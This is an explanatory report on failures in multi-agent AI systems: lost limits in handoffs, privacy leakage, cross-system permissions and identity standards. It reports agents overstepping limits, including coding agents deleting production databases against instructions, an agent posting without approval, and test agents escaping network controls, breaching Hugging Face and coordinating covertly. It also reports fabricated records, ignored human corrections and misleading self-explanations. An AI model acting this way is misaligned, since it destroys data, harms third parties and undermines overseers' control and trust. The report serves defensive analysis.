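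One run is much like the refund case. A coordinating agent asked a legal agent about a special discount for a customer. The legal agent approved it with conditions, including a 12-month limit on price protection and a 7% cap at renewal. The coordinator never passed this reply on to the agent in charge of the customer database, so the final record lacked the conditions. A goal can also change without anyone deciding to change it, as in other runs where an agent passed on a task but dropped or changed a limit such as a price ceiling.

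Agents also failed to ask for what they needed. They could see a directory of the other agents, but the decision to contact one depended mostly on whether the task description named the documents that agent held. One agent wrote a legal memo on a zoning report and stated that nobody had supplied the relevant ordinance, although the only other agent in the system had it. The memo still scored 0.91 out of 1, because the scoring covered the finished document and not how the agents had worked together.

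No agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source. In one task, the agents had to find out who won the 2026 World Cup, and only one of them had web access. Its built-in browsing tool failed twice, so it reported that it had no access, and the team got no answer. In another run, an agent in the same position used a different tool and found that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0.

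Forms didn't always help either. In some security scenarios, an agent named the right computer in its written explanation but entered a decoy in the field that counted.

Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on software to label the runs, and they claim that these failures occur but make no claim about how common they are. Still, the absence of source checks is striking in a collection this large. They found that agents verified each other's claims only where the surrounding system forced a check, so a shop shouldn't count on the refunds agent to look for a replacement unprompted.

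### When information reaches the wrong reader

A handoff can also pass on too much information. Reid and colleagues call it context leakage when one principal's data becomes visible to another. They report leakage rates of roughly 40% when models summarise meetings with several participants, even with explicit privacy instructions.

The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write 20 fictional meeting transcripts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and agree that the colleague shouldn't find out. They also mention something that everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague then joins the meeting with one other person. A model is instructed to summarize the meeting for all five people and to protect privacy.

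Over ten runs per transcript, GPT-4 included the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once in 16 of the 20 meetings. Telling the models to reason step by step made the results slightly worse.

The 40% figure is accurate for the 2023 version of GPT-4, but it doesn't measure handoffs between agents, because the test had a single model read a transcript and summarize it. The test is still relevant because an agent writing a handoff must also leave out what a particular reader shouldn't see.

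Newer models do better but still leak sensitive information. *MuPPET* (2026) tested assistants in group conversations and found that every model leaked sensitive information in a substantial share of them, though the leading commercial models leaked much less than the others and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate. In *MAGPIE* (2025), where agents negotiated with each other, telling them explicitly which information was private reduced leakage by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that agents leak more as a conversation gets longer, and that reasoning models leak more than non-reasoning models.

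In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs using 36 scenarios they wrote in areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed, along with sensitive details and limits on their use, such as "for the coordinator only". An LLM scored how well each fact and limit survived the handoff. A limit scored 1 if preserved, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if dropped.

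In open-ended summaries, the limits scored about 0.80 on average. When summaries were capped at 25 words, this fell to about 0.57, while the score for the facts stayed close to the maximum. The next agent was therefore told, for example, that a customer had been in hospital, but often wasn't told to keep this from the warehouse.

The wording of a limit also affected how often the next agent leaked the information. When the limit was vague, such as "use discretion", the agent leaked it in 73% of cases with GPT-5-mini, 50% with DeepSeek-R1-32B and 38% with Qwen3-32B. Explicit limits brought the rate below 15% for all three models.

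The researchers then added a field listing who was allowed to see each detail. With the correct list, the two main models leaked nothing in 48 cases each. When the list was incorrect, they leaked in 44 of 48, as often as with no limit. Like the "replacement sent" field, a privacy field works only if somebody fills it in correctly. The researchers supplied the correct list, but a working system would have to get it from somewhere else.

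The software that connects the agents may matter too. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested eight popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems with the same material and model. Four leaked in 21% to 43% of cases, and the other four in less than 0.7%.

Splitting up the work can even improve privacy. *1-2-3 Check* (2025) divided the task of summarizing a meeting among agents that extracted the events, separated private from public ones and wrote the summary. A team of three with a dedicated checker was better than a team of two at keeping secrets without losing public information. This fits the results on forms, because the checker's only job was to decide what the next agent should see.

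Leaks of confidential information are easy to miss when the task goes well. In one of the negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, agents for a client and a vendor agreed on a $24,000 credit for a service outage, and the settlement passed all ten checks. But the vendor's agent had revealed a confidential explanation of what caused the outage to argue its case.

### The contact list that never existed

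The AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest in which agents from several companies share a group chat. Each agent has its own computer, email account and memory. The agents ran for about two hours a day, and in May 2025 they took on the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. The team soon consisted of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

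According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 had already made up a budget and a phone when it began to refer to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file. It saved an empty one named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the title of the story.

The file's name now looked like evidence that the list existed, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover the list. Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents themselves and the project's help desk. Sonnet did something similar and included three venues the team had contacted, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

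The agents kept looking for the file even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. AI Digest's timeline of the project, *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, quotes a message from an organiser named Adam on day 73 of the Village. He had heard that the agents thought they had lost responses to their sign-up form, and told them "categorically" that this was wrong. He thought one agent had probably hallucinated the responses and all of them had then recorded the false information in memory.

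Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to end the search. The recap says only that the agents gave up after four days and recognised that the list had never existed. Several corrections had already failed by then. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* says the agents lost more than eight hours and attributes this to their tendency to agree with each other. The event went ahead on 18 June with 23 people.

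Using models from three different companies didn't prevent the mistake from spreading. Real information sometimes failed to spread. Gemini made pictures for the story and emailed one to every other agent, but none of them used it. AI Digest was still trying to work out why only some information entered the agents' collective memory.

This was a single episode with models from the first half of 2025, so it can't be used to estimate how often such things happen. Current models might well notice that the file was empty. But the episode shows that an agent can mislead others through a file in a shared folder, without sending them a message.

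### Handoffs that nobody designed

Any place where one agent writes and another reads can become a handoff, including shared office documents and calendars. Suppose a manager is considering closing the warehouse on Friday, and the manager's agent enters "warehouse closed?" in a shared calendar. A delivery agent could read the entry as a decision and move Friday's collections. Nobody chose or tested a format for this handoff, and nobody may know it took place.

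An agent can also hand work to itself through its memory, for example by writing a short note at the end of a session and starting from it the next day. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes this happening in the AI Village. Within a session, an agent can often catch a mistake by checking its log of actions. But after enough summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as given.

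An outside party may also bring its own agent. Shops usually design a support desk for human customers, but a customer can now have a personal agent write the complaint. The intake agent then receives a summary that has already been through one handoff, and the customer's agent may have left out that a replacement arrived. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can wrongly assume they control every agent in their system when a customer or supplier is using one too. The shop can't inspect the customer's agent's memory or test the agent, but it can ask about a replacement on its own web form and check the answer against its records.

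Reid and colleagues suggest limiting the damage from shared files by labelling each one with who created it and on what evidence, and by periodically rechecking important facts against an outside source. In the Village, a label might have shown that Sonnet's file was empty and newly made. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures would have fully solved the problem. The next agent has to read the label and act on it, and the agents in the Village ignored much plainer warnings from people.

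### Passing on everything, or using one agent

Many companies avoid most of these problems by keeping handoffs simple. In the customer-facing systems described earlier, one agent passes the whole conversation to a specialist, and often only one agent is active at a time. Reid and colleagues conclude that this leaves very little room for miscommunication. In the refund case, the refunds agent would receive the employee's note about the replacement, though it might still overlook it.

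An agent that passes on everything gives the next agent more to read, and agents can lose track of important details in long inputs. It also passes on any private information in the material. In a control test, Wang, Goyal and colleagues gave a single agent the original material with every limit intact, and it leaked information more often than an agent that received a handoff with the limits spelled out as usable rules. The shop could therefore send the whole ticket to the refunds agent, which needs the history, and tell the warehouse only the item and the return address.

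Some developers go further and give the whole job to one agent. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, treat this as the simplest design for agents that use tools. They see the central question as whether the gains from specialised agents outweigh the extra failures from miscoordination. Cemri and colleagues found that the gains on common tests were often minimal, and in the larger comparison of agent teams described earlier, they varied widely from task to task.

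However, a single agent needs a more capable model because it has to understand every tool and choose among them. Xian and colleagues note that an agent with many tools is more likely to call one that doesn't exist or use one wrongly. A single agent also needs all the permissions that the shop could otherwise divide among three.

Splitting the refund task between agents is unlikely to reduce errors, so one agent is probably the better choice. That agent will still depend on some handoffs, such as the notes employees leave in the ticket and the complaint that a customer's own agent may have written.

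## How can permitted actions add up to a result nobody approved?

Companies have long divided permissions among several people to guard against fraud and mistakes, and a shop that lets one agent handle an entire refund loses this protection. Dividing permissions also works less well when a transaction crosses several systems, because each system usually checks only its own step.

Access controls normally check whether an account is allowed to take an action. The payment provider can check whether the refund agent's account is allowed to send $40, but not whether the customer has already received a new lamp.

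### Dividing a job so that nobody controls all of it

Segregation of duties is the rule that no single actor may control every step of a sensitive transaction. For example, an employee who adds suppliers to a company's records may not also approve payments to them. Otherwise the employee could invent a supplier and collect the money. When two people share the work, fraud requires both to take part, and each can catch the other's honest mistakes.

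Companies often enforce the rule with a list of conflicting permissions. Software checks the accounts in a system and flags any that have both "add supplier" and "approve payment".

Suppose a company keeps its suppliers in a purchasing system and makes payments from a finance system. An agent with an account in each can add a supplier and then pay it. Checking each system separately for accounts with both permissions won't reveal this, because each account has only one. The company can catch it by comparing accounts across the two systems.

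That comparison finds nothing if the company splits the two permissions between two agents. But a third agent that directs them both can tell one to add the supplier and the other to pay it, although it has neither permission itself. The third agent then controls the whole transaction, even though every account in every system follows the rule.

A payments agent that accepts every valid request from the purchasing agent won't question a new supplier's missing phone number, as a payments clerk might. The company could tell the payments agent to look for suspicious requests, but the research on shared errors suggests that a second model will often miss the same problems as the first.

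### Four agents and 87 unprofitable deals

Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe this kind of failure in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, published by the consultancy PwC in July 2026. Their example is a global technology company with agents in four business platforms. A sales agent in Salesforce assessed leads, produced quotes and closed deals. It then handed over to an accounting agent in Oracle, which posted the revenue. A procurement agent in SAP bought any outside services needed to fulfil the deal, and a personnel and pay agent in Workday updated commissions and bonuses.

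The security team for each platform approved its agent's permissions. No agent had conflicting access, and every access review passed. Nobody noticed a problem for nine months, until an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission was larger than the deal's margin after paying for outside services. The agents had posted revenue before those costs were fully visible and had raised commissions based on the same deals. No alert had gone off, and the pattern emerged only because a manual analysis of margins happened to combine the right data.

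PwC advises companies on this kind of risk, so it has an interest in the story. It doesn't name a company or give the total number of deals or the amount lost. The account may be a composite of several clients or an invented illustration. The account describes a plausible way for controls to fail, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

In a hypothetical deal, the sales agent records an expected margin of $25,000, the price minus the costs known at the time. The company pays 40% of that margin, or $10,000, as commission. Fulfilling the deal then costs another $18,000.

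| Agent | Action | Check in that system | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Closes the deal | Discount is within the limit | $25,000 |
| Accounting | Posts the revenue | Signed contract exists | $25,000 |
| Pay | Pays $10,000 in commission | Amount is 40% of expected margin | $15,000 |
| Procurement | Buys $18,000 of services | Supplier is approved, order is within the limit | −$3,000 |

Every step passes its check, but the company loses $3,000. If the expected margin is M, the commission rate is r and the later costs are C, the company is left with (1 − r)M − C, so it loses money whenever C is greater than (1 − r)M, which is $15,000 in this deal. If the company had calculated the commission after the later costs, it would have paid 40% of $7,000, or $2,800, and kept $4,200.

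Acciarri and Sullivan present their case as a gap in segregation of duties, but it also depends on a bad rule, because the company paid commission on a figure that left out some of the costs. The chain of agents controlled every step from closing the deal to paying the commission, and no person reviewed the deal as a whole. Yet four clerks in four departments could have followed the same rule and lost the same $3,000. Replacing the clerks with agents removed the chance that a purchasing officer would question an $18,000 order on a deal with a $25,000 margin, though the officer might never have looked at the margin.

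### Permissions that are too broad, too old or borrowed

In PwC's account, the agents had suitably narrow permissions. Many real agents have more access than their tasks require, which increases the damage from a mistake or an attack. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar agent that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Some of this is carelessness, but it's also hard to know what an agent will need, because it chooses its steps during the run. A refund agent might need customs records for one order in a thousand. The shop can grant that access in advance for every order, or let the agent get stuck on the rare order that needs it. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026)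 pose as an open question how to limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions.

Broad access also matters more for an agent than for an employee who would never use most of it. According to NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, agents may try several unexpected routes to a goal and can delete whole datasets along the way. An agent's summary of several files might also reveal something an employee shouldn't know, even if the employee has the right to see each file.

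Permissions can also be out of date. The hypothetical support agent described earlier relied on approvals from start-up when it should have requested new ones. Software usually proves that it has permission by presenting a token, a piece of data issued by a login service. A group at the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used login standards, reports in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that its members have seen agents use tokens that last four months. During that time, an employee may change jobs or a supplier may lose its contract. Even ten minutes can be too long. If the shop approves a refund at 10:00 and an employee sends a replacement at 10:05, the approval is wrong by the time the agent pays the refund at 10:10.

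Many agents don't have accounts of their own. The OpenID Foundation group considers this the most pressing security threat from agents today, ahead of any new kind of attack. People share their passwords, keys or login sessions with agents, so every log attributes the agent's actions to the person. Members of the group report that private equity firms have let AI assistants log in as partners to examine documents for mergers, and that insurers have agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If such an agent wrongly rejects a claim, the insurer can't tell from the log whether the adjuster or the agent did it.

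Shared accounts can defeat segregation of duties too. If an assistant enters invoices and a manager approves them, and both lend their logins to the same agent, that agent does both jobs while the records show two people doing them.

Finally, an agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, and these can keep running after their task is no longer needed. Suppose the shop's agent starts a sub-agent to wait for a returned lamp and then issue the refund. The customer then decides to keep the lamp in exchange for a discount, and the main agent closes the ticket. If nobody withdraws the sub-agent's permission, it could still issue the refund when an unrelated parcel from the same customer arrives. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators can't always see sub-agents. It recommends that organisations stop agents from changing their own privileges. It also recommends that they stop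 agents from delegating privileges without approval, unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who passed it on.

### The confused deputy

An agent can also use its own authority to do something for a person who isn't allowed to do it themselves. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy".

This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to change a delivery address but mistypes the order number. The agent has permission to edit any order, so it sends a stranger's lamp to the customer's house. The order system correctly confirmed that the agent could edit the order, but nobody checked whether the customer was allowed to change it.

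The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published in May 2026 describes a more serious hypothetical case. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with suppliers. To save effort, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

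An attacker then takes over a minor, seemingly low-risk tool connected to the agent. Through it, the attacker can use the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual kind of work, which delays detection.

The agent's permissions were too broad, the organisation had checked them only once, and the other agents trusted it without verification. Fixing any one of these weaknesses would probably have reduced the damage. A rule that only the procurement agent may approve payments would not have stopped the payments, because the procurement agent did approve them. The payment system would also have had to check which person or program was behind the request and whether they had the right to make it.

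### What the remedies fix and what they cost

The OpenID Foundation group's most important recommendation is to give each agent its own identity, linked to the person or organisation it acts for. An insurer could then see that an agent, not the adjuster, rejected a claim. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and listing it in a register. Organisations should regularly check running agents against the register and deny access to any that aren't listed.

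Each entry should also name an owner who can answer questions about the agent and shut it down. Keeping the entries up to date takes work, because owners change jobs and some agents exist for less than a minute. Employees also build agents with simple office tools, and Acciarri and Sullivan warn that the IT department may not know about them.

When one agent delegates work to another, it should pass on only the authority that the work requires. The shop's support agent might have permission to refund up to $200 on any order. For the lamp, it would authorize the refunds agent to pay up to $40 on one order. If the refunds agent then misreads the price as $80, the payment fails. But the support agent has to know in advance what the job requires. If the customer is also owed $6 for return postage, the refunds agent has to stop and ask for more authority. A person who has to answer many such requests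 may start clicking "allow" without reading them, which NIST calls consent fatigue.

Checking permission at the moment of each action catches approvals that have gone out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a central service that decides on every request. In the lamp example, this service could check the shipping record at 10:10 and block the refund. Each check adds a short delay, and somebody has to write the rules and connect the service to the right records. If the service fails, the shop has to choose between stopping all refunds and letting agents pay them without a check.

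Expiry dates limit how long a forgotten sub-agent or a stolen token remains dangerous. The OpenID Foundation group suggests that tokens for most agent tasks should last minutes rather than hours or days. This is awkward for long jobs, which MCP now supports. An agent that works overnight needs many renewals, and if software grants them automatically without checking anything, the agent in effect has a permanent token. Expiry also does little to prevent fast actions such as refunds, which take only seconds.

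None of these four remedies alone would have prevented the losses in PwC's account. The company needed a limit on the whole transaction, such as a rule that commission may not exceed the deal's margin after fulfilment costs. In the made-up deal, that rule would block the $10,000 commission because the remaining margin is only $7,000.

The timing of the check also matters. If the same rule runs before the procurement agent orders the services, it compares $10,000 with $25,000 and allows the payment. The company therefore has to either delay the commission until it knows the costs, which may take months and annoy the sales staff, or pay part of it early and hold back the rest.

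A rule like this needs data from all the systems. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers, so that a deal has the same number in sales, accounting, procurement and pay. They also recommend checking segregation of duties across the whole chain, and putting controls on the software that coordinates the agents that are as strict as those on a financial system. The company would have to make someone responsible for a rule that covers four departments. It would also have to protect the software that applies the rule, because that software needs access to all four systems.

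The shop could use simpler limits. It could cap the combined value of refunds, replacements and vouchers at the price of the order, which would catch the second payment for the lamp. It would also need to cap the daily total, because a limit of $100 per refund doesn't stop an agent from making 50 refunds of $90, or $4,500 in all.

| Remedy | Effect in the procurement scenario | Effect on the commission losses | Main cost |
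|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and named owner | Helps investigators, but the logs still show a trusted agent | None | Keeping the register complete |
| Narrower authority at each delegation | Could keep payment powers away from the minor tool | None, since each agent already had a narrow role | More interrupted tasks |
| Check at each action | Could block the payment if it covers who made the request | Works only if it includes fulfilment costs | Delay, and dependence on a central service |
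| Expiry dates | Shorten the attack | None | Renewals during long jobs |
| Limit on the whole transaction | Caps the payments but may miss changes to contracts | Blocks the excess commission, if the costs are known | Connecting the systems, and later payment |

The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The agents' approval is less useful if they tend to make the same mistakes. For a refund or a commission, a numerical limit takes fewer resources and is easier to test.

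### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0 is a standard for giving software limited access through tokens, and MCP uses it to control access to tools. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who a user is, and SPIFFE gives identities to running programs. Another standard, described in *AI Identity* (2026), lets an agent request approval on a device the user has already registered.

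Chains of delegation are harder to represent. Suppose a person's agent passes a task to a specialised agent, which then calls an agent at another company. The OpenID Foundation group explains that the last service may receive only the name of the agent that contacted it, and nothing about the person or any earlier agent. *AI Identity* lists the lack of a standard format for these chains among the gaps that block adoption by companies. Reid and colleagues also identify agent identity standards as a gap, and the controls they propose depend on such standards.

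NIST's work on this is still at an early stage. Its February 2026 concept paper drew about 650 emailed responses, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when his colleagues begin this kind of project. In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

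On 27 October NIST published ten principles for managing agents' identities in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as a separate identity that an organisation can trace to whoever launched it. An agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should leave a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle.

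A practical guide with tested examples is supposed to follow, but NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, is still asking for comments to help it draft a project description, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI.) The concept paper had left out agents from untrusted outside sources, which would include a customer's own agent that writes to the shop. NIST has since decided to also cover consumer uses.

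The OpenID Foundation is working on narrower technical pieces. It commissioned a white paper on the subject, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), and set up a community group to discuss it. Community groups don't write specifications, which the foundation leaves to its working groups (OpenID Foundation, *Let’s Discuss Identity Management in AI*).

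One of those working groups approved two relevant drafts in June, according to the OpenID Foundation (2026). One draft covers permission to use MCP tools. The other covers what should happen when a rule can't allow an action until something else has happened. A commission that has to wait for the final costs would be such a case, although a company would still have to write the rule and supply the data.

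Some of these controls are already in products. The login company Okta began selling a system for managing agents in April 2026, according to ITmedia's Japanese article *今の認証セキュリティでAIエージェントの普及を支えられるか*, which relies largely on Okta's own account. The system registers a company's agents and issues short-lived tokens for each task. Okta and several competitors are also developing a common standard for ending access. If an attacker took over an employee's account, only services that had adopted the standard would end the account's sessions and cancel its tokens, including those of agents acting for the employee.

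Governments face a similar gap. At a webinar in November, Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated how well existing public systems can perform the checks that an agent's request requires. She rated them strong on confirming the identity of the person who approves an action, partial on establishing whom the agent acts for, and weak on proving that someone may represent a company. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she described the means of confirming that an action falls within an agent's authority as still "to be built".

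She also listed what a grant of authority should record, including who gave it, who may use it, what it allows, how long it lasts and whether the holder may pass it on. A company can keep such a record for its own agents today, but other organisations can't rely on it without an agreed way to read and verify it.

### Doesn't ordinary access management already cover this?

There's a good case that existing identity management can address many of the problems with agents. NIST describes many of these problems as the same ones that have affected identity management for decades, and says companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly limited tokens. Sharing passwords was also bad practice long before agents used them. Biometric Update reports that more of the people who responded to NIST favour adapting existing standards than replacing them.

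Companies that sell new products for agents tend to describe the problem more dramatically. IBM's *The accountability gap in autonomous AI*, a marketing article, argues that agents break traditional access management. But some of the failures it lists, such as access that rarely expires and agents that reuse employees' tokens, are practices a well-run company would already forbid. They are only weak evidence that the existing rules don't work, though they do give companies reason to follow those rules.

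Even a company that follows them still faces three difficulties. It can't fully predict which permissions an agent will need. It has no standard way to verify a chain of delegation that began in another organisation. And access management has never guaranteed that a series of permitted actions makes business sense. Managers and accountants have always had to check that, sometimes by noticing an odd figure while doing something else.

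Ordinary access management, done well, is probably enough for most authorisation work if an agent has its own account and stays inside one system. The refund agent touches six systems, so the shop also needs to cap what the agent can give away per order and check the shipping record before the agent pays.

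## What has gone wrong in real deployments?

Coding agents have deleted companies' databases and interrupted a cloud service, and an agent's bad advice has led an engineer to expose private data. In each case, a model took an action or gave an answer that nobody wanted, and an ordinary weakness, such as a login with too much access, let it do harm.

Most of the well-documented cases come from software and IT work, probably because most agents with real tools are used there, as Stein's download figures suggest.

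### PocketOS and the deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an AI agent deleted the company's production database, which customers relied on. The agent ran into a login credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. A single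 request deleted the database and the backups in the same volume in nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but the data was already gone. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of these customers. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered it by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

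The two companies disagree on some details. Crane writes that every Railway token gives full control. Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token made it easy to end up with the broadest kind. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and that the deletion made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive actions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

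Nobody disputes the most important fault, which was that Railway's API, its interface for other software, deleted volumes at once, while its website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

Another customer had already run into this gap. They asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS case. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. It is unclear whether an agent was involved. PocketOS got its data back, but had no guarantee that it would.

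After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and that it had "violated every principle" it was given. This reply, which news outlets called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. One of the rules the agent quoted against itself concerned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and didn't mention cloud storage. The request that Railway received is much better evidence of the cause than the agent's explanation.

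In a similar case in July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026, *The Agent Incident Registry*). The company founder using the agent learned of the deletion only afterwards.

Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are only advisory, so the limits have to be built into the access tokens and the software that receives the requests. The Replit case supports him, because the agent had been told about a code freeze and could still delete a database.

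### Amazon's Kiro and the 13-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro coding agent change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* attributes this account to four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon said when staff noticed the problem.

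Employees told the newspaper that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them. Amazon says Kiro by default asks before it acts, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. A second person would normally have to approve such a change, but the engineers involved hadn't required that.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of its 39 regions, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Employees had described an earlier outage involving another Amazon coding assistant. Before publication, Amazon had told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second did not affect a customer-facing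 AWS service. The two sides may therefore disagree mainly about whether the second event counts as an AWS outage, rather than whether it happened.

Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake. But its description of AI's involvement as a "coincidence" is less convincing, because the agent's plan led to the deletion that those permissions allowed. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that Amazon's leaders also acknowledged in a March 2026 meeting that "gen-AI assisted changes" were disrupting its main e-commerce business.

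Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and trained its staff. The reviews take a second engineer's time, which offsets some of the time the company hoped to save with agents.

### Bad advice at Meta

The incident at Meta in March 2026 began when an employee posted a question on an internal forum. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's permission, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For about two hours, engineers could see large amounts of company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

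Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. A footer identified the agent as a bot, and Clayton argued that the engineer who acted on the answer should have known better or made other checks. By contrast, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), from the OECD's incident monitor, describes a "rogue" agent that "acted without approval".

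Both descriptions are incomplete. The agent took an action when it posted on the forum, and the engineer who ran it hadn't approved the post, but a person made the change that exposed the data. The unapproved post mattered because the engineer had no chance to read the answer first and decide not to share it. The only remaining check was the judgement of a colleague who had needed help with the question.

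In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, points out that the agent could cause the breach without privileged access, as long as someone trusted its output. A chatbot could have done the same harm if the engineer had copied its answer into the forum without checking it.

### Security tests that reached other companies

The largest incident of 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with their safeguards reduced for the test. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They also turned an internal software system into a message board and used it to coordinate without human direction, another example of a handoff that nobody designed.

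*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and made the incident public on 21 July. It said its own customers' data was unaffected and that the test conditions were unlike those of its products. It promised stricter network limits, better isolation and more monitoring.

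Similar disclosures followed. Meta said in August that a testing contractor's misconfiguration had let one of its models reach the internet, where it broke into another company's service (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents in its tests had targeted real people and organisations. One had created fake online identities to pressure somebody into approving malicious code. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled some protections. It contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it.

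These incidents are weak evidence of how often a refund agent or an office assistant would misbehave, because the testers had asked for attacks and removed safeguards. But they do show that agents are harder to test safely than chatbots. A tester can delete a chatbot's worst answer, but has to make sure that an agent with working tools can't harm anyone outside the test.

### How much was the model's fault?

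The table compares the cases. Its last column is a judgement about what would probably have worked.

| Case | Failure point | Could a chatbot without tools have caused the same harm? | Existing control that would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent could still delete production data during a freeze | Only if the founder had run a deletion it suggested | An account with no right to delete production data |
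| Amazon, December 2025 | Broad permissions and no second approval | Only if an engineer had followed advice to delete the environment | Approval by a second engineer |
| Meta, March 2026 | An unapproved post that a colleague trusted | Yes, if somebody had shared and followed the same advice | Approval before posting, or a review of the change to data access |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | An over-broad token and immediate deletion | Very unlikely, since a person would have had to find the token and use it | A token limited to web domains |
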